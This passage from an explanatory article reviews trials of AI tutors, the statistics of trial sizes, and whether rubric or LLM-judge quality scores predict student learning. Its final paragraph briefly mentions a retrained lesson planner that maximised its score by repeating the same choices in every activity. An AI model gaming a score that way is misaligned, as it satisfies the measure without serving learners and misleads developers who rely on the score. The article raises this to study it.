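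Students have used other tutors much less. In two US school districts, researchers tested an AI reading tutor that elementary pupils were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never came close to using the tutor enough for the researchers to find out whether it works. If the full hour a week raised scores by 0.3 SD and the benefit were proportional to time, five minutes a week would raise them by 0.025 SD, too little for almost any trial to detect.

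It is hard to judge a tutor's effect from its heavy users alone. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor used by 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the heavier users may simply have been keener on mathematics. The more hopeful finding is that half the students reached two problems a week, possibly because teachers chose the problems and students could speak to the tutor aloud.

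Whether low use counts as a fault of the tutor depends on who is using the trial's results. It matters to a school buying a tutor, because the school's benefit depends on all its students, including those who ignore the tutor. But a developer comparing two ways of giving hints learns almost nothing from students who never read them.

### Lower grades in Maryland

An AI tutor can also affect learning by changing what else students do. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to offer students an assistant based on GPT-4o. Instructors selected the materials it drew on and could set it to explain directly or to tutor.

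Students with access to the assistant got lower final grades. The difference was 0.37 SD among sections of the same course and 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second figure was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Among students with access, recorded participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes on the course website also fell by 0.90 SD.

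Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other learning. About 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. The university commissioned the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and its provost is a co-author, so bias against the assistant is unlikely to explain the result.

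The grades are harder to interpret than an exam score. Instructors knew whether their class had the assistant, and different instructors set and marked different work. If participation counts towards the grade, a student who posts less loses marks even if she knows just as much. The participation figures also depend on how many quizzes and discussions each instructor sets.

The precision of the estimate also depends more on the number of instructors than on the number of students. Suppose instructors' average grades typically vary by 0.4 SD, because some mark more strictly or teach better. With 15 instructors in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.15 SD (0.4 × √(2/15)), even if every class had thousands of students. A fall of 0.29 SD is only about twice that standard error. Comparing similar courses should reduce the error, but restricting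 the analysis to sections of the same course can leave fewer instructors. The trial is good evidence that simply adding an AI assistant to a course can fail to help, but weaker evidence that the loss is as large as 0.37 SD.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that an AI tutor improved learning without reducing the effort that students put into reading. Their study, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, involved 334 university students preparing for an exam that offered a reward. The students received a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor, or a textbook with an AI tutor that was available only after some independent reading.

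### The same chatbot with better problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. All the students used the same chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

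The algorithm estimated how well a student had started, how quickly she was learning and how good she could become. After each problem, it updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts she had made and the quality of her conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated several possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and gave her the first problem in it.

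On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher. Chung and colleagues attribute this to greater engagement. They say the gain equals as much as 6–9 months of schooling by some estimates. The Hechinger Report calls that "eye-catching" for a five-month course. Such conversions depend heavily on how much students learn in a normal year, so the 0.15 SD figure is safer to quote.

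The estimate is also imprecise. With 385 students in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.29 SD. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Chung and colleagues set these criteria in advance and found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

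Both groups used the same chatbot, so a rubric for single replies would probably have scored it about the same in each, even though one group learned more. Part of a tutor's value comes from what it asks the student to work on next, and ratings of replies mostly don't measure that.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Duration | AI tutor compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, nearly 1,000 students | Four sessions | Books and notes | Unaided exam in the same session | −0.19 SD without safeguards, −0.01 SD with them |
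| Harvard, 194 students | Two lessons | Active-learning class | Test straight after the lesson | About twice the gain |
| UK, 165 students | Seven weeks | Human tutors; written hints | First question of the next unit | +5.5 points over humans, +10 over hints |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Two years | Usual remedial sessions, often with software | District mathematics test | +0.06 SD a year |
| Maryland, 2,379 students | One semester | Same or similar courses without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
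| Taipei, 770 students | Five months | Same chatbot with a fixed order of problems | Unaided final exam | +0.15 SD |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the trials addressed different questions. The most favourable results, from Harvard and the UK, come from short trials in which the tutor had a lot of human support. Harvard's instructors planned the tutor's lessons. Eedi gave LearnLM the student's mistake and an explanation of the misconception, and had a teacher check every message. In Tennessee and Maryland, students mostly had to decide for themselves when to ask for help and what to ask, as most people do when they use AI tutors outside a trial.

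A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group receives. Tennessee's control students were already getting small-group teaching, often with practice software, so the trial measured what Khanmigo added beyond that. Oreopoulos and Low mention a trial in eleven schools in Ghana, where Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 SD with two sessions a week in school. Rori might raise scores much less for students who already have good software and a specialist teacher.

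Differences between the tests probably account for some of the remaining gap. Harvard's test covered a lesson students had just finished, while Tennessee's covered all of middle-school mathematics. A student who has finally understood common denominators might go from 20% to 80% on a fractions quiz but answer only one or two more questions correctly on the district's test. Both results would be accurate, but the gain on the quiz would look many times larger.

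These explanations are plausible, but the trials can't confirm them. The trials also differ in the students' age, the subject, the country and the underlying model, and six trials are too few to separate the effects of so many differences. It would be better to change one thing at a time within a trial, as Chung and colleagues did with the order of problems. For example, researchers could repeat the UK trial with half of LearnLM's chats unsupervised.

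### Why trials cannot rank many tutors

A developer might still hope to settle arguments between benchmarks by testing all the leading tutors on real students. The obstacle is sample size. Suppose one tutor really is better than another by d standard deviations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If they randomise individual students, each group needs

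n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

students, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. For d = 0.1, which is larger than the yearly effect in Tennessee, n is about 1,570. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so d = 0.05 needs about 6,300 students per group. A trial of the reading tutor, with its hypothetical effect of 0.025 SD, would need about 25,000.

Randomising classes raises these numbers, because classmates have the same teacher and tend to have similar scores. A 25th student from the same class therefore adds less information than a student from a new one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With m students in each class, researchers have to multiply the sample by

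design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, randomizing whole classes instead of individual students multiplies the required sample by 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. Each group then needs about 7,200 students, or nearly 290 classes.

Adjusting for students' earlier test scores can reduce the number of students a trial needs. If earlier scores correlate at 0.8 with final scores, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation in final scores, and a trial that randomises individual students needs about 565 in each group. This is one reason the Tennessee trial could detect small effects. But the adjustment doesn't make a contest between many tutors practical.

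Comparing ten tutors with one another means testing 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false winners on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 45, which raises the number of students needed to about 3,360 per tutor, or 33,600 in total. The total rises to about 155,000 if the researchers randomise classes and don't adjust for earlier scores.

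Small trials give misleading results. Chung and colleagues examined the studies in a recent meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education and found that the median group had only about 36 students. At that size, a difference must be about 0.46 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, every significant result in favour of the tutor will be at least four times the true size, and these are the results that researchers are most likely to publish.

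AI tutors also change faster than trials can be completed. The UK trial used a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by the time the report came out, Google was advising anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. A two-year trial of ten tutors would rank products that had changed by the time it ended.

Switching tutors between sessions, as Eedi did, lets researchers compare them with fewer students, because each student tries both and differences in ability largely cancel out. With 74 tutored students, Eedi could estimate the difference between LearnLM and human tutors to within about seven percentage points. But this works only for outcomes that researchers can measure before the next switch. If the fractions student has had four sessions with one tutor and three with another, researchers can't tell from her exam result in June which of them taught her more.

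## Whether quality scores predict learning

Trials can't compare every tutor with every other, so developers will keep choosing between tutors by rubric scores, expert preferences and LLM judges. This is reasonable if the scores have predictive validity, meaning that tutors with higher scores tend to produce more learning. To test that, researchers need a quality score for each of several tutors and a measure of how much comparable students learned from each.

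### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A drug trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate can be closely related to the real outcome and still be misleading about a treatment's effect. Patients who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared some of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given the placebo.

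A quality score for tutoring could mislead in the same way. Suppose a student already understands fractions and correctly answers every question the tutor asks in the style of reply B. The transcript looks like excellent tutoring, and she does well on the test, mostly because of what she knew beforehand. Across many sessions, higher quality scores will go with higher test results even if the tutor's questions taught the students nothing.

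If a tutor raises its score by switching from replies like A to replies like B, students may understand each sum better but finish half as many. Whether they learn more overall depends on which effect is larger, and a score for single replies reflects only the better understanding.

A good check on a surrogate measure looks across many treatments to see whether those that improve the surrogate most also improve the real outcome most. In education, the equivalent is to assign students to different tutors at random and see whether the tutors with the highest quality scores also produce the most learning. A correlation between scores and learning across one tutor's sessions is weaker evidence.

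### Mathematics lessons with ratings and test gains

Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on human teachers. In a study presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Hardy and Kim used recordings of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from a project that followed about 350 teachers in four US school districts. Sixteen language models rated the teaching from transcript segments, each with three kinds of prompt. Hardy and Kim compared these ratings with those of certified observers, who had watched the lessons on video, and with how much each teacher's students gained on tests.

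Using two established rubrics, 63 observers scored the mathematics teaching from 1 to 3, and 19 scored more general qualities from 1 to 7. The main analysis covers four aspects of a lesson: managing behaviour, using discussion to build understanding, using precise mathematical language, and dealing with students' errors.

To estimate the gains, Hardy and Kim used value-added measures. A statistical model predicts each student's end-of-year score from earlier scores, background and classmates. A teacher's value added is then roughly

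value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

If the model predicts an average of 60 for a class and the class averages 63, the teacher's value added is 3 points. Education researchers widely regard value-added measures as the best statistical estimate of a teacher's effect on test scores, but the estimates are noisy. A class can also beat its prediction because of a lucky year or help at home.

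The comparison itself used Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order in which two measures put the lessons:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four lessons make six pairs. If ratings and value added put four pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A tau of 0 means that the ratings are no guide to the order, and a negative tau means that higher-rated lessons tend to come from teachers whose students gained less. Because only the order counts, a model that rates everyone generously loses nothing. (The formula above ignores ties, which are common on a three-point scale and need an adjustment.)

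### How weakly expert ratings track gains

The certified observers' own ratings had only a slight relationship with value added:

| Aspect of the lesson | Tau between expert ratings and value added | Robustness checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Managing behaviour | 0.07 | 7 of 7 |
| Discussion that builds understanding | 0.02 | 7 of 7 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | 7 of 7 |
| Dealing with students' errors | 0.02 | 5 of 7 |

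If there were no ties, a tau of 0.12 would mean that the experts' ratings and value added agreed on the order of 56% of pairs, and 0.02 would mean 51%. Elsewhere in the paper, Hardy and Kim give slightly different figures for the experts, between 0.03 and 0.14. They also cite earlier research that combined the ratings for each teacher, which should reduce the noise. In that research, the ordinary correlation with value added was 0.09 for the mathematics rubric and 0.18 for the general one. Even a correlation of 0.18 means that the ratings account for only about 3% of the variation in value added.

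Hardy and Kim consider this signal weak but real. A single rating covers at most 15 minutes of teaching, while value added covers a year. They compare predicting value added from a rating to predicting a baseball pitcher's results after watching a few innings of one game.

The last row of the table matters most for AI tutors. Observers judged whether the teacher got to the root of a misunderstanding or only corrected the procedure, which is close to how tutoring rubrics are used to score a reply to a mistake. Trained, certified experts watching video could barely use this judgment to tell which teachers' students gained more.

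### What the language models rated highly

The models did worse, with a typical tau of about −0.15 between a model's ratings for dealing with students' errors and value added. Models that agreed more with the experts didn't predict gains better, and their ratings were often more negatively related to gains. A developer who chose a model judge by its agreement with experts, the usual check, could therefore have chosen one of the worst predictors of learning.

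The models' scores agreed more with each other than with the experts' scores, even across different aspects of a lesson. This suggests that the models' scores reflected a shared general impression of good teaching.

Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining models. Giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge lowered the typical tau for dealing with errors from −0.15 to −0.28. Keeping only the lessons on which three models gave the same rating produced values below −0.2 for managing behaviour. These figures include a correction for noise in the value-added measures, which moves them further from zero, so their signs are more informative than their exact sizes.

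Changing the model or the prompt didn't reliably fix the problem. The choice of model and prompt together reliably accounted for only 15% of the measured error, and models with extra reasoning did no better than comparable models without it. A few smaller or older models had scores that correlated slightly better with learning gains. But those scores seem to have reflected superficial features of the transcript that happened to go with higher gains, rather than the rubric, so these models aren't promising judges either.

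### How far the classroom result carries

Hidden differences between classes could explain the negative correlations. For example, a teacher may spend more time on errors because the class is struggling in ways that the prediction didn't account for. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that their sample of lessons may contain such differences, but report that their conclusions held when they adjusted for several of them. Random noise in value added can't explain the negative correlations, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

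The models also had less information than the experts, because a transcript leaves out the board, the students' faces and most of what happens while nobody is speaking. Hardy and Kim included smaller language models trained specifically to rate these lessons, to check that the transcripts contained some usable information. The prompts for the large models were fairly basic, though. The simplest contained a few sentences describing the aspect to be rated and an instruction to give a single number, whereas many judges of AI tutors get detailed criteria for each problem.

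The study's biggest limit is that it looked at human teachers in front of whole classes. An AI tutor works with one student, and the chat log contains everything the two of them typed, so a judge may well do better with it. The study is good evidence that agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a link with learning, but it doesn't show that scores for AI tutors are unrelated or negatively related to learning.

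### When moves and mastery rise together

In *Tutor CoPilot* (2025), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues measured both teaching and mastery in live online tutoring. They gave a randomly chosen group of human tutors an AI system that suggested what to write to the student. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were about four percentage points more likely to master a topic.

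It is tempting to conclude that the questions caused the extra mastery. But random assignment only shows that access to the system changed both. The effect on mastery has two parts:

effect on mastery = (change in moves × effect of the moves on mastery) + effect through everything else

Suppose access raises the share of lessons with a guiding question from 40% to 50%, and a guiding question makes mastery 10 percentage points more likely. The added questions then account for 0.1 × 10 = 1 of the four points. The other three might come from clearer explanations, fewer mathematical mistakes by the tutor, or time saved in composing messages. The two averages would be the same even if the questions accounted for none of the four points. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving some tutors only suggested questions and others only suggested explanations.

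Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* that three of the moves from Tutor CoPilot have already shown predictive validity for student learning: affirming a correct attempt, asking a guiding question and prompting the student to explain. That claim is too strong to rest on the moves and mastery having risen together. Even if students also mastered more in lessons with more of these moves, the reason may be that stronger students made the moves easier to use.

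Thomas and colleagues' own study tested whether tutors' training scores predicted the quality scores of their tutoring sessions. Eighty-six undergraduates who tutored middle-school students in mathematics took short training lessons on six moves, including these three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored transcripts of their real sessions. Tutors who scored one SD higher in training scored 0.25 SD higher in their sessions. For responding to a student's error, however, the correlation was −0.02, even though tutors had improved more in that lesson than in any other. Thomas and colleagues call the overall result predictive validity, but the training score predicted only another quality score, and they didn't measure what the middle-school students learned.

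### AI tutors with both scores and gains

Few studies of AI tutors measure both teaching quality and learning. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 (87.5%) evaluated pedagogical quality, 34 (38.6%) reported any later outcome for the learner or the task, and only 10 measured human learning. Even a study that measures both can't test whether quality scores predict learning if it covers only one tutor, because it then has only one average score and one average gain.

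An AI tutor can score well on quality without improving learning. Adak and colleagues describe a trial of a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley, which made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

Published correlations between AI tutors' rubric scores and their students' post-test gains are hard to find. StudentBench has most of the data needed to calculate one. Northcutt and colleagues had experts compare lesson plans and also ran a trial with 2,383 adults in summer 2026. Each adult took a GRE-style test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions. Taken together, the AI tutors' students gained about as much as the human tutors' students, and about six percentage points more than the adults who watched videos.

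Northcutt and colleagues report that models that did poorly on their teaching leaderboards, which are mostly based on the experts' comparisons, still produced gains similar to those from human tutors. They suspect that reply speed is part of the reason. Typical reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the mathematical half of the study, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more problems right gained more. In the verbal half, none of these associations was statistically significant. Even the mathematical results don't show that speed caused the gains, since a student who is learning quickly will get more practice problems right whatever the tutor does. If speed does matter, ratings of lesson plans or transcripts would not measure its effect.

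This is not yet evidence that the expert scores fail to predict learning. The experts rated lesson plans and practice problems, and simple text rules scored the conversations, so nobody judged the tutoring hour as a whole. The gains are also too noisy to rank the tutors. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, and each tutor had about 163 sessions, so the standard error of a tutor's average gain is about 16.4/√163 = 1.3 points before any adjustment for pre-test scores. At that level of noise, a difference between two tutors must be about 3.5 points to be significant, which is more than half the benefit of having an AI tutor.

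### How noise can hide a real link

More students per tutor would make each average gain more precise, but a correlation across tutors also depends on how many tutors there are. The usual test of a correlation r across n tutors is

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With ten tutors, the correlation r has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a t above 2.31. For the eleven StudentBench tutors that have both expert ratings and combined learning gains, the threshold is about 0.60.

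The correlation that researchers observe will also tend to be smaller than the true one, because both measurements contain noise. Classical test theory calls this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the gain)

Suppose the true correlation between teaching quality and learning is 0.5, the score has a reliability of 0.36, and the average gains have a reliability of 0.81. The expected correlation is 0.5 × √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.27. The table shows how this affects the number of tutors needed for an 80% chance of a significant result:

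| Reliability of the score | Reliability of the gain | Expected correlation | Tutors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 46 |
| 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 106 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 240 |

A reliability of 0.36 is realistic for one teacher's rating of one conversation. A tutor's average over hundreds of rated conversations should be much more reliable, so a careful study could get close to the second row. Improving the reliability of the gains is harder because it requires many more students.

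With ten tutors and an expected correlation of 0.27, a study would have about an 11% chance of finding a significant link between quality scores and learning. If it observed exactly 0.27, the 95% interval would run from about −0.43 to 0.77, so the score might favour worse tutors or predict learning very well. A non-significant result would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the score is useful. To be significant, the correlation would have to be above 0.63, which would exaggerate the link, as significant results in small trials do.

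Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula, as Hardy and Kim did for the noise in value added. In this example, 0.27/0.54 recovers the true correlation of 0.5. But the correction also widens the interval, here to between −0.80 and an impossible 1.43, so it can't make up for having too few tutors.

### A study that could settle the question

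Nobody needs 46 competing companies for such a study. A developer could make dozens of versions of one tutor that differ in how soon they explain, how often they ask questions and how quickly they reduce their help. If all the versions used the same underlying model, they would also be similar in speed and accuracy, so those differences would be less likely to distort the result. The study might then go as follows:

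1. The software assigns each student to a version at random.
2. Teachers score a sample of each version's sessions without knowing which version they are reading or how the students did later. They also score every version's replies to the same set of student messages, so that no version benefits from having had stronger students.
3. Three weeks after the last session, every student takes a test without help, including those who stopped using the tutor.
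4. The researchers calculate the correlation across versions between the scores and the average test results, adjusted for earlier results, using a plan that they published in advance.

The study would be large but not impossible. Suppose the versions' true effects on learning have a standard deviation of 0.1 SD, and earlier test results remove 64% of the variation in final scores. About 153 students per version would then give the average gains a reliability of 0.81. If the teachers' average scores had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.43. The study would then need 41 versions and about 6,300 students. If the versions' effects varied half as much, it would need about 25,000 students.

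Randomising by skill instead of by student could reduce these numbers. One version might teach a student to add fractions and another might teach her about ratios, with the pairing chosen at random for each student. The test three weeks later would cover both skills, so researchers could compare the two versions using the same student's results. One weakness is that a student who learns to check her answers in the fractions lessons may do the same with ratios.

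The researchers should also analyze beginners and more advanced students separately. Because of the expertise reversal effect, high scores on a rubric that rewards withholding help might predict more learning for advanced students and less for beginners, so the correlation across all students could be close to zero.

Finally, the versions should include some that developers have trained to raise the score. A score might predict learning well among ordinary tutors but stop doing so once a tutor has learned to maximise it, as the retrained lesson planner did when it repeated the same choices in every activity. A developer who wants to use a score for training needs to know whether it will still predict learning afterwards.
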